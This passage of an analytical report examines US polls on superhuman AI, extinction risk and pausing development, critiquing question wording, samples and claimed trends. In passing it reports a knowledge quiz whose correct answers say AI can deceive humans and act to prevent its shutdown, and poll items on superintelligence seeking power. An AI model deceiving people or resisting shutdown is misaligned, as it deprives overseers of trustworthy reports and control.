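| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
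| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The headline figure of 64% is the sum of the first two rows. It is a fair count of the people who want development to wait, so it supports a prohibition that ends once there is proof of safety, but a campaigner for a permanent ban can claim only the 30%. An AI company could add the 34% who want proof to the 16% in the last two rows and say, just as accurately, that at least half of Americans would accept superhuman AI at some point. A news report should therefore give the 30% and the 34% separately.

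The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), at one point puts "(64%)" right after the condition about safety and only then mentions never developing superhuman AI. A hurried reader could wrongly conclude that 64% want proof of safety and that others want a ban, when the 64% includes both groups.

Tegmark claims in the Future of Life Institute's press release that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This claim is weaker because it apparently counts everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". That includes the 11% who were content with normal business processes, the 16% in the ambiguous group and a few people who weren't sure. Many of these people may dislike a race, but they didn't say so.

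The poll produced a second figure of 64%, for support of an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. For this question, people could support or oppose each approach on a list, and 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) must have supported both halting development and continuing it under strict rules. Regulating AI like software and regulating it like pharmaceuticals were also among the three most popular approaches, though the rules for drugs are far stricter. The question that made people choose one position is better evidence because it didn't let them support conflicting positions.

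#### What respondents had read

Before giving their position, respondents read the long descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI discussed earlier, which included examples of military planning and rapid self-improvement. But both descriptions ended by mentioning supporters as well as critics. For superhuman AI, supporters' claims of "enormous benefits" balanced critics' warnings of "extreme risks".

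If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, respondents had also rated a list of benefits and a list of risks for each kind of AI. The result then reflects what people think after several minutes on the subject, as in the University of Maryland's briefing survey, though these respondents were given much less information.

The descriptions may have affected the results less than one would expect. Only 18% of the people who opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, or about 12% of all respondents (0.18 × 64%), took a softer view of expert-level AI. Most of the others who opposed either kind of AI opposed both, so their answers may have depended more on a general attitude to advanced AI than on the details of either description.

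#### Whether the sample was random

Bryson Gillette says that it reached people by text message and through a panel, and that "All respondents were randomly selected." This could be true of the text messages in a limited sense, if the firm drew phone numbers at random from a list, but its report doesn't identify the list. The report mostly calls the respondents "adults", yet describes the groups in its knowledge quiz as percentages "of voters". If the firm took the phone numbers from voter files, as pollsters who use texts usually do, unregistered adults could have entered the sample only through the panel.

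The claim is even less clear for the panel. If its members signed themselves up, picking some at random would give a random sample of volunteers, not of the country. The report omits the panel's name, how its members joined, the response rates for both methods, and how many of the 2,000 people came from each. Until the firm publishes these facts, readers should treat the poll as an ordinary mixed online sample, with an error that could easily be twice the stated 2.2 points.

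An error of that size would hardly change the main finding. Opponents of superhuman AI under current conditions outnumbered supporters by four to one, and they would still be a majority if the 64% were ten points too high. The 30% for "never" is a less reliable estimate of support for a permanent ban. If it were also off by about ten points, the true figure could be 20% or 40%.

#### Knowledge and opposition

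The institute emphasizes the finding that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. Among respondents who scored high on the quiz, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored low. But the quiz tested knowledge of what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving humans and acting to prevent people from shutting it down. Someone who had followed the warnings about AI would get those questions right and also be likely to oppose superhuman AI, so the quiz partly measured exposure to the warnings.

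The results differ when knowledge is measured by self-rating instead of by the quiz. People who described their knowledge as advanced or expert made up 36% of the supporters of superhuman AI, and Bryson Gillette notes that people who claim the most experience with AI tend to hold views similar to those of people with low quiz scores. Some people surely overrate their own knowledge, but those who work with AI every day also know things the quiz didn't cover. The poll can't show whether learning more about AI makes people more cautious.

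#### Whether it was the first

Seven years before this survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about developing human-level AI. In 2023, AIPI asked about superintelligence, and the Sentience Institute asked about banning AI smarter than humans. These earlier polls contradict a literal reading of the Future of Life Institute's statement that, to its knowledge, this was the first large public survey specifically about American attitudes to developing "AGI" and "superintelligence".

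In May 2024, Dupont and colleagues published a Public First poll of American adults with a section on superintelligence, defined as AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Only 23% thought that trying to create it was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI labs were trying. About 47% thought a superintelligence would probably seek power for itself, 40% thought it would probably try to destroy human civilisation, and 18% thought it would lead to an end to war. The 23% figure is more convincing because the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who wrote the report's foreword, hoped the public would come to support AI and urged the United States to lead in developing and adopting it.

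The institute could reply that superintelligence was one subject among many in those surveys, while nearly all of its own questionnaire was about expert-level and superhuman AI. On that narrower reading, the claim may well be right. None of the earlier American polls discussed here offered as many answers between banning the technology and racing to build it.

### YouGov's repeated questions

YouGov has asked about AI often enough to give some idea of trends. On April 3, 2023, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). Eight days later, the figure was again 46% in a smaller sample of citizens, but AI Impacts records that the share who weren't concerned had risen from 40% to 47%. Fewer people were undecided in the second poll, which listed AI among nine possible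 threats.

By March 2025 the share who were concerned had fallen to 37%, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of a YouGov poll. The wording seems to have been nearly the same. In April 2023 the open letter calling for a pause had just been in the news, so the fall may show that concern fades when the headlines do, as opposition to nuclear power partly did after Three Mile Island. The 2023 surveys leave no doubt about the starting point, but one later reading is thin evidence for a trend. (Support for a six-month pause was 69% in the poll of April 3, 2023, 56% in June and 58% in August.)

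YouGov's question about AI's effects on society shows how easily a false trend can appear. In AI Impacts' list, the share expecting positive effects fell from 29% in June 2023 to 20% in a poll of August 20 and 15% in a poll of citizens a week later. By March 2025, it was back at 29%. The drop may reflect a change in the middle answer, which AI Impacts gives as "neither" in June and "equally positive and negative" in August. Hopeful people with some doubts would find the August wording more attractive. The share expecting negative effects varied much less, between 35% and 40%.

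### Which changes are real

Only a few American results from this period repeat both the question and method of an earlier poll. The table compares them with some pairs of results that look like trends but aren't.

| Comparison | Same question? | Same method? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about a threat to human existence: 44% in 2015, 55% in 2023 (Monmouth University Poll) | Yes, with new questions before it | Phone, but more mobiles | A rise of uncertain size |
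| AI would do more harm than good: 42% in 2015, 41% in 2023 (Monmouth University Poll) | Yes | Phone, but more mobiles | No visible change |
| Human-level AI by the end of the 2030s: 56% in 2023, 55% in 2024 (Dupont and colleagues) | Yes | Same firm | No visible change |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race: 46% in 2023, 37% in 2025 (YouGov) | Apparently | Same firm | A probable fall |
| AI will do more good than harm: 9% in 2023 (Monmouth University Poll), 38% in 2025 (Quinnipiac University) | No | No | Nothing about change |
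| Against human-level AI: 27% in 2018 (GovAI), 57% in 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | No | No | Nothing about change |

The Monmouth and YouGov polls cover different years, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether worry was rising or falling. Worry could have risen between 2015 and early 2023, peaked that spring and then declined.

The 38% in the fifth row, which the Future of Life Institute quotes from an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll, is about four times the share of optimists in Monmouth's poll two years earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. 46% of Monmouth's respondents chose "equal amounts of harm and good". In Quinnipiac's poll 44% expected more harm, which leaves at most 18% for everyone in between, so the wording of its question evidently pushed most people to take a side.

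The 2018 and 2025 polls don't show whether opposition to human-level AI rose or fell, because they offered different answers. In 2025, 17% thought expert-level AI should never be developed and 40% wanted proof of safety first. Zhang and Dafoe hadn't offered the second answer in 2018, so someone who wanted proof could have chosen "somewhat oppose", "neither" or even "somewhat support". If both 2025 groups count as opponents, opposition appears to have doubled, from 27% to 57%. If only the 17% count, it appears to have fallen by ten points.

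In AIMS, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In AIPI's poll, 63% agreed that regulation should prevent or delay superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines support for a permanent ban with support for a conditional one. The polls also differed in their samples, sponsors and preceding questions, so the similar percentages can't show that opinion held steady between 2023 and 2025. All three polls do suggest that more Americans wanted to restrain superintelligence than to speed it up.

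A client who wants to measure a real trend should copy an old question and the questions before it word for word, and use the same kind of sample. Monmouth's question has the longest baseline for worry about AI. For superintelligence, the best candidate is the Sentience Institute's question about a ban, preferably with a random half of the sample seeing a reversed version.

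## Comparing polls taken in 2026

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results of Public First's six-country poll for Politico. It also recounts that in September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which President Trump rejected, saying America should lead the AI race.

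By mid-October, at least six other national polls had asked Americans about AI. Depending on the headline, a reader could have concluded that most Americans believe AI threatens human survival, that most want to stop superintelligence, or that hardly anyone wants to stop AI.

Three of the polls used random samples: AP-NORC's, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026); Quinnipiac's, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026); and one reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Bryson Gillette, which also conducted the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. The table shortens most of the questions. The one in quotation marks is Quinnipiac's exact wording, taken from *No matter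 how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of surveys for Our World in Data.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Same poll | September 13–15 | Same sample | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue it for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
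| YouGov for CBS News | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults, opt-in panel | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults, probability-based panel | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Adults, random phone calls | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
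| Bryson Gillette | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults, probability-based panel | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high risk |

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown in AI development good and 13% called it bad.

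### Concern and belief

Politico summarised its main result as "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes this summary but replaces "say" with "fear" in its headline. The 63% combines three answers, and the mildest, "moderate risk", was the most common. People who chose it may accept that a disaster is possible without expecting it or worrying about it. The other 37% saw a significant risk or thought disaster almost certain.

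Quinnipiac's 73% is also easy to overstate, because people can worry about something they don't expect to happen, and the phrase "could potentially" makes it easy to say yes. Roser takes the figure to mean that most Americans "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That reading is defensible if taken literally, since people don't worry about things they consider impossible.

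Some of the concern about human survival may be general unease about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey with the same title as the September one, 38% were very concerned about AI in general. The same share were very concerned about human survival in September. If people had weighed extinction separately from everything else they dislike about AI, fewer would probably have been very concerned about it.

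A threat to human survival can also come from people using AI that remains under their control. When Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In a CBS News poll with an opt-in sample, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others.

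The ABC poll is the most useful for judging how extinction compares with other dangers, because the same people rated several risks on one scale:

| Risk from the growth of AI | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

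Respondents clearly weren't calling everything a high risk, so the 33% deserves to be taken seriously. It is also close to the shares who gave the stronger answers in Politico's poll (37%) and Quinnipiac's (38%). The three questions used different words, and the match may be partly luck. Still, a journalist could more safely write that about a third of Americans see a serious danger of extinction than that most of them expect it.

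### AI and superintelligence

Only the Bryson Gillette question in the table is about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI technology in general, which includes chatbots in schools and software that screens job applicants. A teacher tired of marking machine-written essays could say AI is developing too fast without ever having thought about superintelligence.

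Opinion on data centres is even less useful as a guide to opinion on superintelligence. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community. When Quinnipiac gave them three possible reasons, 72% of these opponents chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A campaigner against superintelligence can't assume that these opponents are allies, because many might welcome a data centre that was quiet and paid for its own power.

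Bryson Gillette also found that 61% of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, close to the 58% who opposed building it. This suggests that loss of control is a main reason for the opposition, but we can't tell from these two figures alone whether the same people gave both answers.

The 58% is lower than the 64% in the firm's 2025 poll, but this doesn't mean opposition fell. The 64% included people who wanted proof of safety first, and they could reasonably give either answer when asked whether they support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI. The earlier poll also covered all adults and gave respondents a much longer description to read.

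### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Politico's poll did not include an option for people who want AI development to slow down, so they had to choose between a pause, carrying on and "don't know". Quinnipiac offered four positions. Slowing down was the most popular, at 47%, and another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated.

A rough calculation shows how the two results could be consistent. Suppose both samples held the same opinions, and everyone who wanted to stop would have chosen Politico's pause. They would account for 30 of the 48 points. The other 18 would have come from the 47% who preferred to slow down, so about four in ten of that group would have accepted a pause. Even if the polls are consistent in this way, a newspaper could report 30%, 48% or 77% as the share of Americans who want to curb AI development.

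CBS reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, whereas 30% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll chose the option to stop. The most likely reason is that the stop Quinnipiac described applied only to powerful systems and would end once someone could evaluate their safety. The one CBS described sounds permanent and would presumably include the AI people already use.

Respondents also want things that may be incompatible. In the CBS poll, most people thought the US must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted to slow it down. A Fox News poll from December 2025 made voters choose (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). About 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac's September poll also included a trade-off, and 86% supported independent safety standards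 for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development".

None of the questions in the table is about whether Congress should ban superintelligence. A voter can oppose companies building it and also oppose a federal law against it, perhaps because they distrust the government or think China would ignore the ban. Sanders could fairly cite Bryson Gillette's 58% as evidence that voters share his worry, but not as the level of support for his bill.

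### Voters and other adults

Politico's results show how much the choice of population can matter. Politico sorted respondents into right and left by how they had voted in 2024:

| | All adults | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 22% | 16% | 13% |

More people answered "don't know" in the whole sample than on either side, so the adults in neither group must have been much less certain. Suppose the right and left were equal in size and together made up two thirds of the sample. Then, for everyone else:

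- pause: (48 − 2/3 × 51) / (1/3) = 42%
- don't know: (22 − 2/3 × 14.5) / (1/3) = 37%

Here 51 and 14.5 are the averages of the figures for voters on the right and left. A poll of these voters alone would have found 51% in favour of a pause, which would have been reported as a majority. Bryson Gillette polled only registered voters, so if unregistered adults are similarly undecided about superintelligence, opposition among all adults is somewhat below 58%.

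Pollsters themselves can be careless in describing the population they surveyed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a press release on a survey from February and March, describes the 1,330 respondents as adult citizens. The center's topline, published in August, calls them "U.S. adults".

The share of independents in that survey who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also changed, from 72% in the press release to 61% in the August topline, although both documents report the same interviews. The topline counts people who didn't answer the party question as independents, which raised the group's size to 162. A reader who compared the press release with the summer wave, in which the figure was again 61%, would wrongly conclude that it had fallen 11 points.

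### What the polls agree on

In all of these polls, more people leaned towards caution than towards speed. Eight times as many people in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast as thought it was developing too slowly. People favoured a slowdown by about four to one in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and a pause by about three to two in Politico's. The pollsters found respondents through random phone calls, panels recruited by post and opt-in panels, so an error in any one method can't explain the shared result. However, all of these methods miss people who refuse surveys.

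Roser reached a similar conclusion about AI in general by comparing five surveys from 2026, all with random samples. In each survey, more people answered negatively than positively, but the positive share depended heavily on the answers available. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, and only 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned about AI. In the ABC poll, people had to call AI good or bad for society, and 42% called it good. The negative shares were much closer, at 52% and 57%. The two polls asked different questions, but many people who would choose a middle answer seem to think AI does more good than harm if they have to pick a side.

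One poll seems to contradict all this. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 56% of the 2,011 registered voters HarrisX polled in July had a favourable view of AI and 36% had an unfavourable one. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters a few months earlier found 26% favourable and 46% unfavourable (The Washington Times, 2026).

In the NBC poll, 28% of respondents took neither side, compared with 8% in the HarrisX poll. This explains only part of the gap, because among people who took a side, 61% were favourable in the HarrisX poll and 36% in the NBC one. Opinion is unlikely to have improved between March and July, since no other series of polls shows an improvement. The HarrisX questionnaire also asked whether AI could spare people repetitive tasks and whether it was the start of a new industrial revolution. If those questions came first, they would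 have made respondents more favourable to AI. The samples may also have differed.

Even if the HarrisX figure is right, it doesn't conflict with a wish for caution, because people can enjoy using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down. In the ABC poll, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57% said it was bad for society.

In the random samples, young adults were also more negative about AI than older adults, although they use it more. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Annenberg's summer wave, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more worried than those over 60 about the speed of AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI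 is developing too fast, poll finds*. This finding doesn't depend on opt-in samples, which are least reliable for young adults.

The polls agree less about party differences. CBS reports that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship. YouGov conducted that poll, but days later its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In other polls, the gap ranges from 7 points on being more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) to 22 points on the pace of development (AP-NORC). In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Democrats are more worried on all these measures, but many Republicans are worried too.

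### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

The simplest test is a question that the same pollster asked before and after the warnings. Quinnipiac has one, on whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives:

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

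Opinion had become more negative well before September and then held steady. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the design effect. If the September margin was similar, only a change of about 5 points or more would have clearly shown that opinion had moved. However, this question is about daily life, and a person could become far more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm to their own routine.

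Other polls also show that caution was widespread before the warnings. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026), compared with 64% in AP-NORC's late September poll. The two polls used different kinds of sample, so the lower figure in September isn't evidence of a fall. But if the warnings had greatly changed opinion on the pace of AI, AP-NORC's figure would probably have been higher.

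There is clearer evidence that attitudes to AI soured in the year before. In a survey that began on March 31, YouGov (2026) found that 46% of adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be negative, up from 35% to 40% in its polls between 2023 and 2025. Gallup, which had finished its interviews by May 11, reported that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

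#### Annenberg's two waves

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 people in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part in both waves. Both waves ended before September, so they can't measure the effect of the warnings, but they show how steady opinion was beforehand.

| | February–March | June–July | Change, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) |
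| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 points (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The rise in opposition to data centres shows that this survey could detect a large change. The changes in views on AI's overall effect and on regulation were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Interviewing the same people twice made the comparison more precise. Among the 1,241 who answered both times, opposition to data centres rose by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points (9.0 to 16.1). The margin was 4.9 points when Annenberg treated the waves as separate samples. Separate samples would have to be nearly twice as large to be as precise.

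The panel also offers some evidence on whether people's opinions of AI are real. Annenberg found that people's answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often they used AI, where 1 would be perfect. People's opinions of AI were about as stable as their reports of using it, which would be surprising if most of them had been guessing.

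The time of year can also affect changes between two waves. The share of people who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, with the largest fall among people under 30. The summer holidays may explain some of this fall, so it is better to compare waves run at the same time of year.

#### Fear of extinction

Questions about human survival show more sign of change, but over years rather than weeks. Monmouth's phone poll of January 2023 found 55% at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac, also by phone, found 73% at least somewhat concerned in September 2026. The share giving the strongest answer was 25% in Monmouth's poll and 38% in Quinnipiac's. With margins of error of 5.7 points for Monmouth and about 3.3 for Quinnipiac, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 6.6 points, and these gaps are 18 and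 13 points. The wording is similar, but "concerned" may be easier to agree to than "worried", and the polls asked different questions beforehand. Fear of extinction has probably grown since early 2023, but the two polls can't show how much of that growth came in September 2026.

Quinnipiac's 73% is not comparable with the 37% who told YouGov in March 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov asked whether AI "will cause" the end, while Quinnipiac asked whether it "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with. Comparing the two figures would suggest that concern had doubled in 18 months.

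YouGov says concerns about AI were rising quickly in its September 18–21 poll, so the warnings may have had some effect. The October ABC poll used a different question about extinction from the September polls, so comparing them can't show whether those concerns had eased by then.

Both outcomes have precedents. In YouGov's polls, concern about the end of the human race was high in the weeks after the 2023 open letter and lower two years later. But Pew Research Center (2026) found that general concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, as chatbots spread, and was still 52% in June 2026. The best way to find out whether the concern measured in September will last is for Quinnipiac to repeat its question on human survival, word for word, when AI is out of the headlines.

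### How much voters care

People can hold a view about extinction without letting it affect how they vote. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), The Argument reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

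By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. So more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction prioritised other issues. About two thirds of those who prioritised AI didn't expect extinction, and they may have been thinking about jobs, schools or data centres.

False answers can explain only a little of this. If 6% of respondents had been bogus and 80% of them had called extinction likely, the true share would still have been about 24%. A better explanation may be that "likely" had no near date attached, or that people see nothing a politician could do about it. Some may also answer without thinking about what it would mean.

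However, "don't care" is too strong. Someone who can't pay the rent may name prices and housing and still be frightened of AI. A top-two question measures what comes first in people's minds, and most issues score low on it.

Questions that ask how important a goal is, without making people choose between goals, show what people approve of but not what they would give up for it. In AP-NORC's September poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting American workers, as did majorities about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Quinnipiac's finding that 74% consider guardrails for AI very important has the same limitation.

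Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on an issue before it can change their vote. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party. In Annenberg's spring wave, 24% thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump, the largest share to give that answer on any of eight subjects. So even a voter who ranked AI first might not have known which party to choose.

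Bryson Gillette's 58% figure measures how many voters oppose superintelligence, not how many would change their vote over it. It therefore can't support Mousicos's suggestion, made days before the November elections, that fears about AI could influence them.

The Argument's 6% may have been out of date by then, since the poll came three months before the warnings. Jain argues that opinion can shift quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. There is some sign of this in the same poll, where voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which Jain describes as the two most exposed to AI.

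A client who wants to know how much the public cares about superintelligence should first ask people to name their top two issues, without mentioning AI. The client could then ask those who oppose superintelligence whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked if that candidate wanted to allow it.
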